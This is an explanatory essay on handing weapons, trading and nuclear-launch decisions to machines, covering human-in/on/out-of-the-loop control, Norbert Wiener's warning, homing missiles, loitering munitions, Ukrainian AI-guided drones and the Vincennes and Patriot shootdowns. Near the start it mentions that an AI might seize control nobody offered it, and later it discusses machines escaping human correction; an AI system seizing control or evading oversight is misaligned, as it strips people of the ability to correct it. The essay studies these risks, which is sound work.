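# Handing life-and-death and financial decisions to machines: guided missiles, the 2010 Flash Crash and the Soviet Dead Hand

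## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it act on a rule or a goal that people set earlier, without a person deciding each time. Thermostats, land mines and share-trading programs all work this way. Governments and firms delegated decisions with very large consequences, including what to destroy, long before modern artificial intelligence.

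Guided missiles that steer themselves toward a target have been in wide use since the Second World War, and nobody can recall the "fire and forget" kind after launch, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre explains in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share and futures indices down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, according to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known as the Dead Hand, to send nuclear launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* presents it as fully automatic, which is disputed.

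These cases are relevant to a common claim in arguments about AI, that people would never let machines make important decisions. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe require it to have real power over weapons, money or infrastructure. If people reliably refuse to grant that power, those accounts fail at an early step, however capable the systems become, though an AI might still seize control that nobody offered it. But Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Human Control Principle* that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines." His examples include stock trading, traffic lights and the Dead Hand.

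That list includes very different arrangements. A traffic light and a nuclear launch system may both run without anyone's approval, but it would be odd to say that both involve handing over the same degree of control. The claim also has two parts that need separate evidence: that people would not hand over important decisions, and that if they did, they could always take them back.

### Orders, rules and goals

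Some machines only carry out an order. A cruise missile flies itself to its target, often over a long distance, but as Scharre points out, a person chose the target. Because that choice came before launch, the delegation may be quite small even when the engineering is very sophisticated.

Other machines apply a rule when a condition is met. An air bag inflates when its sensors register a crash, and a mine explodes when something sets off its fuse. People decide in advance what such a machine will do in a whole class of situations. The machine then detects when one occurs, so nobody chooses the particular moment or victim.

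Even simple rules can produce results that nobody wanted. Defense One recounts how two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs for a textbook on insect genetics, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's, so each round raised the price by about 27 percent. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after fifty-two rounds, and on 18 April 2011 the listed price topped $23.6 million. Either rule would have been harmless if the competing seller had been setting prices by hand. The essay therefore advises militaries to ask which other automated systems, friendly or hostile, will operate around an automated weapon.

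A machine can also choose how to pursue a goal. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, writes that such a system needs a model of how the world works and responds to the system's actions, a "value function" that encodes the goal, and a set of potential rules to search through when making a plan. In the same volume, the engineer Dimitri Scheftelowitsch describes a goal in software as a function that takes the observed state of the world and returns either a yes or no (whether the goal has been reached) or a number (how good the state is). The designer writes this function, but the search produces the actions, so the machine may take an action the designer never considered. This is much less likely with an air bag.

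### In, on and out of the loop

Another distinction is what people can do while the machine is running. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. A banking app, for example, prepares a payment and then waits for the customer to press "confirm". With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it in time, as when cruise control holds a car's speed and the driver can brake. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the action once the machine is on. An air bag works this way because it inflates faster than any driver could react.

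Scharre and Horowitz, in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), stress that these terms describe the relationship between person and machine, not how intelligent the machine is. Nor do the terms measure how much the person's role is worth. *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (Breaking Defense, 2018), which covers the views of former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, gives the example of a coding error that makes an AI confuse inert training rounds with live ones. The human in the loop would discover the error only after giving the order to fire.

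By contrast, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, say that a fighter pilot has meaningful control even with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and while relying entirely on sensors and computers to know that it is there. Their test has three parts: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision, has enough information to judge that the attack is lawful, and is properly trained to use a weapon that engineers have designed and tested for effective control. An officer who approves live fire believing it is a drill fails the first part, so both sides can agree that a required approval isn't sufficient for control. They differ over how often real operators have the information they need.

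Scharre notes that an operator on the loop, who supervises a weapon and can shut it down, may not know that it is malfunctioning until it has attacked the wrong target.

The choice between these arrangements is still open. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, covers a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved that April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both the passage and the reply can be true, since the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and the official was describing the present.

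Writers also sort machines by complexity, into *automatic*, *automated* and *autonomous*. In Scharre and Horowitz's version, an automatic device gives a simple mechanical response, like a toaster or a trip wire. An automated one follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. They reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, such as a thermostat that learns its owner's habits, so that nobody could predict their behaviour just by inspecting the code. Boulanin reports that the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body, draws a similar line between systems bound by fixed rules and systems that compose and select their own courses of action toward a goal.

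These categories are hard to keep separate in practice. Scharre and Horowitz list self-driving cars under "automated" but discuss an "autonomous car" a page later. Official usage doesn't follow the categories either. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced with commentary in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, and it doesn't require any learning. The directive doesn't cover mines, although they fit its wording fairly well. As late as July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a field with no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

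Complexity is probably the least useful of these scales for judging whether people have ceded control. A mine and a toaster are about equally simple, and both run with nobody in the loop.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), was an early and influential critic of the second half of the claim, that people could always take control back. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine must remain under its makers' control, so that they can step in and change its policy at any moment.

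He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he objected that if they understand it only after the machine has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and stopped.

Even when a machine is slow enough to stop, people need both a way to stop it and the knowledge that they should. Wiener compared the lack of that knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles can be sound but no longer send signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner has ample time to switch it off, but goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

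Wiener then applied this to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to program the pushing of the button, and that simpler automata were probably in use already. The learning machines could not train on real nuclear wars, so they would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that these passages overlap strongly with later discussions of AI risk.

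Wiener's evidence was thin by later standards, consisting mainly of a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, plus some well-chosen fables. But his points about speed and information don't depend on learning. They apply equally to a machine that follows a fixed rule, so they can be tested against the history of missiles, markets and nuclear command. He said less about whether people would choose to build such machines, mostly taking it for granted that they would.

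### Five questions for each case

The distinctions above turn into five questions that work for a weapon, a trading program or a launch system.

1. What does the machine decide? Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless until one names the task. A self-driving car steers, but its passenger still picks the destination. Using a weapon involves finding and tracking possible targets, choosing one, timing the shot, steering and detonating, and people can keep some of these tasks while handing over the rest.

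2. Who chose the rule? There are always people somewhere behind a delegated decision. In CNAS's summary (2016) of the case of autonomous weapons, humans would program the weapon and launch it, and it would then select targets according to parameters set beforehand. But the programmer, the official who approved the design and the operator who switched it on may be three different people, and perhaps none of them foresaw the situation in which it acted. Horowitz and Scharre discuss the resulting worry about an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible.

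3. How long do people have to intervene, compared with how long the harm takes? The comparison matters more than either number alone. Ten minutes is plenty for correcting a silly book price and useless against a program that does its damage in one second. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that shoot down incoming rockets, and Scharre says that keeping a human in the loop there would not be possible, because the engagement is too short. Following Wiener, the time available should run from the moment when somebody could know that something is wrong, which may be well after it went wrong.

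4. Can anyone undo the harm? A bookseller can reset a price and an exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can reverse a death. Where mistakes are cheap to reverse, people can hand over a decision, see what happens and adjust. Where they are permanent, the rule has to be right the first time, including in circumstances that nobody has been able to test.

5. What does the machine do when it loses contact with people? Designers can make it stop, make it carry on, or make it treat the silence as information. On many trains the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle. The Pentagon's 2023 directive leans the same way: a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or get further input from its operator, and if it has no link to the operator, only breaking off remains. In Reader Supported News' account the Dead Hand worked in the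 opposite direction, with silence from the Kremlin as one of the conditions for launch. A fire-and-forget missile just keeps flying toward its target.

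## What does a guided missile decide after launch?

The first guided missiles used on a large scale decided almost nothing in flight. Germany fired the V-1 and the V-2 at London, Antwerp and other cities in 1944 and 1945. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft. A gyroscope and a magnetic compass kept it on its heading, and a small propeller in the nose turned in the airflow and drove a counter. When the counter reached the number the launch crew had set, the controls tipped the aircraft into a dive. The V-2 was a rocket that steered only while its engine burned, for about a minute. The engine cut out at a set speed, and the rocket then flew on much like an artillery shell.

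A US Navy textbook, *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery Volume 2, Fire Control*, lists eight ways of guiding a missile, from "pre-set" to "homing". The V-1 belongs at the pre-set end. It carried nothing that could detect a target, so Britain could not divert it with a decoy and had to mislead the launch crews instead. British intelligence used double agents to send Germany false reports of where the V-1s were landing, in the hope that the crews would set the wrong distance.

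### Torpedoes that steered toward noise

Homing weapons, which steer toward a target by sensing it, were in use at sea by then. German submarines took their first acoustic torpedo, the Falke, on patrol in March 1943. Its successor, the G7es or Zaunkönig, followed in August. It travelled at 24 knots and turned toward the noise of a ship's propellers. Germany used it widely from September against Atlantic convoys and their escorts.

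Weapons that search for their own targets are about as old as homing. The American Mark 24 was an anti-submarine torpedo dropped from aircraft. The US Navy called it a mine to conceal what it was. It swam in a preset circle until it picked up a sound to follow, and it could search for about ten minutes. The crew that dropped it had picked a patch of water where they believed a submarine to be, whereas a U-boat commander who fired a Zaunkönig had usually picked out a ship.

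The Allies soon learned to exploit this. By the end of September 1943, transatlantic escorts were towing noise-makers, which the British called Foxer, several hundred metres behind them. A Foxer was far louder than the ship's propellers, so the torpedo circled the decoy until it ran out of power. The noise also interfered with the escort's own sonar. Germany designed another version of the Zaunkönig to get past Foxer, but surrendered before finishing the tests.

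A torpedo that follows propeller noise can also follow the submarine that fired it. The Zaunkönig ran straight for 400 metres before its seeker began steering, and U-boat crews had orders to dive deep or fall silent after firing. Some histories attribute the loss of two U-boats in the winter of 1943–44, U-972 and U-377, to their own Zaunkönigs. Neither boat had any survivors, so this is an inference at best.

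The sinking of the American submarine *Tang* is much better documented, but it shows a different kind of failure. In October 1944 the last torpedo the *Tang* fired circled back and sank it, and the captain, who survived, saw the torpedo coming. The torpedo had no seeker; its steering malfunctioned, and it would have run in the same circle whether or not the *Tang* was there.

### How homing works

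The Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1956, applied the same idea to heat. A homing missile of this kind first needs a contrast between its target and the surroundings. The Sidewinder's sensor detects infrared radiation, so a hot jet exhaust stands out against a cold sky. The sun also stands out, and early Sidewinders sometimes steered toward it.

Palumbo (2010), in the *Guest Editor's Introduction* to an engineering journal's issue on homing missiles, classifies seekers by the source of the energy they detect. A passive seeker, like the Sidewinder's, detects energy that the target gives off. A semi-active seeker follows the reflection of a radar or laser beam that an outside source points at the target, usually the ship or aircraft that fired the missile. An active seeker carries its own transmitter. In a semi-active system, Palumbo writes, the source of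 the beam is largely responsible for selecting the target, whereas an active missile is self-sufficient once it has locked on. Transmitters are heavy and need a lot of power, so active homing usually begins only in the last part of the flight.

Next, the seeker tracks the contrast. It keeps its sensor pointed at the source and measures how quickly the direction to that source changes. Sailors use the same information to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer while its compass bearing stays constant, the two ships are going to collide. A homing missile steers to keep the bearing constant so that it hits the target. This in effect aims the missile at where the target is going to be, because a missile that always pointed straight at a moving target would end up chasing its tail.

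The most common steering rule is called proportional navigation, and it fits on one line:

*a = N × V × ω*

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration the missile should make, *ω* is the rate at which the line from missile to target is rotating, *V* is the speed at which the two are closing, and *N* is a constant that designers usually set between 3 and 5. Suppose *N* is 4, the closing speed is 900 metres per second and the line is rotating at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second. The missile should then accelerate sideways at 36 metres per second squared, nearly four times the acceleration of gravity. When *ω* is zero, the missile flies straight because it is already on a collision course.

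The missile repeats this calculation throughout the approach. Its measurements get better as it closes in, which is why Palumbo rates homing as the most accurate form of guidance. But the formula contains nothing that identifies the target, so a missile that has locked on to the wrong ship will intercept it just as precisely.

### Locking on before or after launch

With *lock-on before launch*, the seeker finds the target while the missile is still attached to the aircraft or launcher, so a person can check that it is tracking the intended target before firing. A pilot carrying an early Sidewinder heard a growl in the headset when the seeker detected heat, and could see which aircraft the missile was pointing at. After launch, the seeker might still lose that aircraft and follow a flare or the sun instead.

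With *lock-on after launch*, nobody can make that comparison. According to Palumbo, such a missile first flies toward the target's predicted position, sometimes receiving updates on the way, and then uses its seeker to look for the target there. This last phase can begin from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. If the area holds only one object of the right kind, the result is the same as before. If it holds several, the seeker's settings and the relative positions of the missile and the objects determine which one the missile follows.

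Armed forces had good reasons to accept this. A crew that has to lock on before launch must fly close enough for the missile's seeker to detect the target. *Fire and forget*, an older article on American munitions, notes that this could expose aircraft firing the Maverick missile to attack from the ground. Locking on after launch could also increase range, by about 33 per cent for the AIM-9X, a modern Sidewinder, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lock-on after launch*. But it was expensive. A former Air Force general told the writer of *Fire and forget* that the ability to lock on to a tank after launch had helped make another missile, the Wasp, unaffordable, and the programme was cancelled.

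### The loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. Both hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned to carry helicopters and stores. Twelve men died. The ship burned out and later sank with three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters, according to the official count in Hansard (1982). British troops then had to cross much of East Falkland on foot.

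A defence minister told Parliament that the fleet had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that shows up on radar as a large object. The minister said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

*Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) gives a much fuller reconstruction. Gordon Brooks, who had served as an officer on the *Atlantic Conveyor*, worked from ships' logs, declassified files, the official inquiry and letters from people on the British side, and checked them against published Argentine accounts. In his version, the pilots rose briefly above the horizon, switched on their radar and saw two large ships behind a small one. They selected the largest, which was probably the carrier HMS *Hermes*, and released the missiles within about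 30 miles of it. The missiles then flew on inertial guidance at around 10 miles a minute. They would have switched on their own radar roughly 5 miles from where *Hermes* should have been, with about half a minute left to find a ship.

The small ship in front was the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*, which had fired chaff to one side of the missiles' path. Brooks thinks the missiles probably locked on to the chaff briefly and lost it as they flew through. They would then have had to search again. Ahead of them were *Hermes*, which had turned its narrow bow toward them, and the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was turning its side toward them. A lookout on *Hermes* remembered a missile coming at the carrier before it suddenly swerved to his right and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

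Why was the *Atlantic Conveyor* turning that way? British commanders had agreed that the big ships should point their ends at an incoming Exocet to look smaller on its radar. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was supposed to show its stern, because there were cluster bombs stored near the bow. But *Hermes* ordered it onto a course of 040 degrees, at a right angle to the line of the attack. *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a web page that sets out the same research, considers four explanations:

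- *Hermes* wanted to hide the ship among drifting chaff.
- *Hermes* wanted to get it out of the area that the missiles would search.
- Someone used it deliberately as a spare target.
- The order was a mistake.

The turn would have taken about two minutes, which left no time for either of the first two to work. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, said he would never have authorised the third. Brooks suspects that somebody meant to send "turn 40 degrees to port", which would have put the stern toward the missiles, but sent "turn to port onto 040" instead. This explanation fits the numbers well, but no witness has confirmed it.

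The accounts also disagree about the intended target. Woodward wrote that the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*, the first warship they came across. A signal that *Hermes* sent that same evening, listed in an archive under the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* files, named *Hermes* as the target, as Brooks does. Brooks's case for the effect of the turn is less certain, because he infers the ship's final heading partly from the way the smoke moved, and nobody can rerun the attack with the stern facing the missiles. But in his account, Woodward's and the ministry's secret briefing to the prime minister, the missiles met chaff and then went on to a ship that had none. By protecting the warships, the chaff probably put the unprotected ship next to them in more danger.

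Five days later Argentina tried again with its last air-launched Exocet. The Royal Naval Association's *30 May* recounts that the missile, released about 20 miles from the carriers, picked up the frigate HMS *Avenger* instead. Chaff deceived it and it fell into the sea. In both attacks the missile's own radar settled on a ship other than the carriers, and the British used chaff. The outcome depended heavily on what else the missile could reach after it lost its first target.

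### Weapons that search for hours

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s, can search for a target for hours instead of half a minute. It is a small propeller aircraft with a warhead, called a loitering munition because it circles over an area until it finds something to attack. When its sensor detects a radar transmission that matches a type in its memory, the aircraft dives at the source and explodes.

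The people who launch a Harpy choose the area and the kinds of radar it will attack, but they need not know which radar it will hit, or whether any will switch on. An Exocet crew at least has a particular ship in mind. The Harpy's targets are likely to be military, since few civilians operate air-defence radars, but its rule doesn't account for who is standing next to them. The same manufacturer later returned some of the decision to people with the Harop, which adds a camera and a radio link so that an operator can pick the target and call off the attack.

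### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming is the main reason to delegate decisions to machines. Most attack drones are remote-controlled, and many are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which pilots steer using a live video feed. If the enemy jams the radio signal, an ordinary drone crashes or drifts away. Both armies have therefore added *machine vision* to drones. The pilot marks a target on the screen, the drone stores its image, and software steers toward that image even if the link is lost. This is lock-on after launch, but with a person looking through the seeker when it locks.

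The technology worked poorly at first. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer that had been testing machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The institute concluded that June that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

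That picture is now out of date for the final approach, though the evidence for the change varies in quality:

- **Footage.** Russian forces intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes. It shows the drone holding its lock and continuing after the signal fails. This is good evidence that the method works, but says nothing about how often.
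- **Scale.** Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some of them on thousands of drones. People in the industry told the same outlet that the software often still needs improvement.
- **Soldiers' accounts.** A drone pilot in the Kharkiv region credits AI guidance for a hit on what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. He thought he had no chance of reaching it otherwise.
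- **Official statements.** Ukraine's government says that a human must make any decision to strike. But a ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) has software that analyses live video in the last phase "to identify military equipment", after the drone has switched from manual to autonomous control. It isn't obvious how both are true of the same drone, unless the software is only looking for something that a person picked out beforehand.

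How much the software does also depends on how long it controls the weapon. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites a report that the automated phase covers the last several hundred metres. An FPV drone flies that distance in seconds, and its pilot has usually seen the target on screen shortly before. A long-range drone may lose satellite navigation far from its target and find its way by comparing the ground below with stored images. In that case, it is possible that no one has seen the target that day.

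Claims that drones find and choose their own targets have much weaker support. In May 2025 Ukraine's Digital Transformation Minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mothership" drone that carries two attack drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War judged that it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was. The same month a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a Russian drone, flying in test groups of two to six, that detects, classifies and selects targets with no operator authorising the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. If the description is accurate, this is the most significant handover of decisions to a machine in the war so far, but the evidence comes largely from Ukraine's examination of Russian equipment. Other claims come from the drones' sellers. United24 Media's *New AI-Guided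 Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* draws on one developer's public materials and job descriptions, and EurAsian Times' *New Russian Drones "Reshape" Ukraine War; AI-Powered Autonomy Outmaneuvers Kiev's Defenses* is an opinion piece about a drone that a Russian firm presented at a forum in October 2025.

Both armies have also spent heavily on keeping the pilot connected. From 2024 Russia produced large numbers of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and Ukraine hurried to catch up. Around January 2026 Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. These efforts suggest that many units hand the final approach to the machine because they lose the link, and would keep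 a person in control if they could.

### Does it matter that a person chose the target?

One could object that a homing missile decides nothing, because a person has already chosen its target. American policy comes close to this view. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that the Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's examples include fire-and-forget missiles and missiles that lock on after launch. On this view, the Exocets that hit the *Atlantic Conveyor* simply missed their intended target, as a shell might land on the wrong house.

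The objection is right about a missile that locks on before launch, and mostly right about a drone whose pilot has just marked a tank on the screen, but it is much less convincing for the Exocets. A stray shell lands wherever the wind and the gunner's error take it, whether or not anything is there. The Exocets went from one object to another according to a rule, and the British knew roughly what it was, so they turned the carriers end-on to look small and fired chaff to imitate something big. Neither defence would work against a shell already in the air. They can only work if the choice of target is still partly open after launch, as it was for the torpedoes that circled a Foxer.

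The Exocet's rule settled which ship was hit and burned, although the missile could not consider whether a container ship was worth sinking. People had built the rule, picked the search area and accepted the risk of what might be in it. Following a rule may not count as deciding in the usual sense of the word, but people can delegate a choice to a machine that doesn't deliberate. How much the rule settles depends on how many objects in the search area fit it, and on how much the people firing know about them. It settles almost nothing when the target is a lone warship on an empty sea. In this case there was a merchant ship in the middle of a carrier group, and twelve people died when the missile hit it.

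The Pentagon also distinguishes between guided missiles. Its directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), expressly covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". The objection fails completely for the Harpy and, if the reports are accurate, for the Russian swarm drone, because the people who launch them choose only an area and a description of what to attack.

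## How have automated air-defence systems killed the wrong people?

Armed forces automated missile defence early because a crew working by hand often has too little time to respond. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With an antenna 20 metres above the water, the radar can first detect a missile flying at 3 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. An Exocet covers that distance in roughly 85 seconds, and a missile three times as fast takes less than half a minute.

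People can press a button about a quarter of a second after seeing a light, but a crew needs much longer to notice the contact, work out what it is, choose a weapon and wait for the interceptor to arrive. When the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired on an aircraft in 1988, 38 seconds passed between the captain turning the firing key and the missiles hitting, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Against the faster missile, those 38 seconds alone would use up all the time available.

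Hesitating can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two Exocets at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors while the ship's automatic gun was on standby. The US military then told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding.

### From manual to automatic

Aegis, the system on the *Vincennes*, connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. In manual mode, operators direct each engagement. In the semi-automatic modes, the computer prepares the shot and a person must approve it. In a mode called "auto-special", Aegis fires at anything that matches preset rules unless somebody stops it. The crew sets these rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. On the *Vincennes*, one rule classed an unidentified contact as "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

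Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a radar-controlled gun that shoots at missiles within about a mile. An operator can fire it manually, or it can find, track and shoot at targets by itself. A "hold fire" setting prevents it from firing in either mode. The *Vincennes* had two of these guns. That day, one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with hold fire on, so it could track targets but not shoot.

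Patriot is a land-based system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever the computer classifies as a threat unless the operator intervenes.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian airport and a military airfield. Nearby, the *Vincennes* was fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats and had entered Iranian waters during the fight. During the airliner's seven-minute flight, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in its control room.

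Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry recovered the ship's data tapes, which show what Aegis measured second by second. The airliner climbed the whole time, transmitted a civilian code and stayed inside its air corridor. It was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Much of the crew, however, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward them.

The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a misread signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator queried it and received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But his set picked up replies only from a fixed distance and didn't follow the aircraft unless he adjusted it, so the code probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The code never appeared again,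 and Aegis's automatic queries received only the civilian one. By then the operator had announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

The reported dive is harder to explain. Shortly before the captain, Will Rogers, fired, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own console showed it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as the cause, in which someone under stress who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers was following the boats on a large screen that could not display altitude.

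Rogers had told his superiors that he would shoot at 20 nautical miles, but he held his fire because the ship had detected no radar transmissions of the kind a fighter might make. Meanwhile the ships broadcast repeated warnings, some on a military frequency that airliners don't normally answer. The inquiry found that the standard wording of the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the Americans meant. Rogers decided to fire when the aircraft was about ten miles away, and all 290 people on board died.

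The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports were unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. Crowe had at first told the public that the plane was diving, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

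Crowe also argued that without the F-14 report the contact would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. That label came from a standing instruction to identify everything flying out of Iran as an assumed enemy. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled that day. People had therefore made hostility the default before Aegis or anyone on the ship detected the aircraft.

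Crist and Crowe defended the captain's decision, given what he had been told. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and test operators psychologically, but it disciplined nobody.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Fifteen years after the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to use correct data, Patriot crews in the invasion of Iraq acted on incorrect data. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew therefore believed that their own radar was under attack. The Tornado did not reply to IFF queries, apparently because of a power failure that its crew could not have noticed, according to FlightGlobal (2004). A Patriot missile killed both airmen,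 Kevin Main and David Williams.

Accounts differ on whether a person fired the missile. A British minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. American investigators found that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, so the computer would fire unless somebody overrode it. In either case, the computer misclassified the jet and the crew accepted the classification.

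Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* gives the British inquiry's list of contributory factors, which includes Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the aircraft's route and the battery's "autonomous" operation. "Autonomous" here refers to the battery's lack of communications with other units, not to its firing mode.

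According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, the software was quick to fire partly because much of it came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost anything at that height would be hostile, and letting one missile through might kill millions, so it made sense to lean heavily toward shooting. Patriot, however, worked at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft.

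An air-defence system can classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires, because friendly aircraft can far outnumber real targets. According to a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 friendly flights, but two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

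The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to examine each contact, but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

After the Tornado's loss the Army took its Patriots off automatic fire. It kept the computers in automatic mode so they would keep tracking threats, and put the launchers on standby. On 2 April a false reading showed an incoming Scud. According to Breaking Defense, an officer ordered crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. Readying the launchers reconnected them to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The Register (2004) reports that two missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

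The Army had meant to put people back in the loop, but this depended on everybody knowing exactly what each setting did. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and that more automation requires more expertise from operators. Even good crews have trouble staying attentive in a job that Major General Michael Vane described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic."

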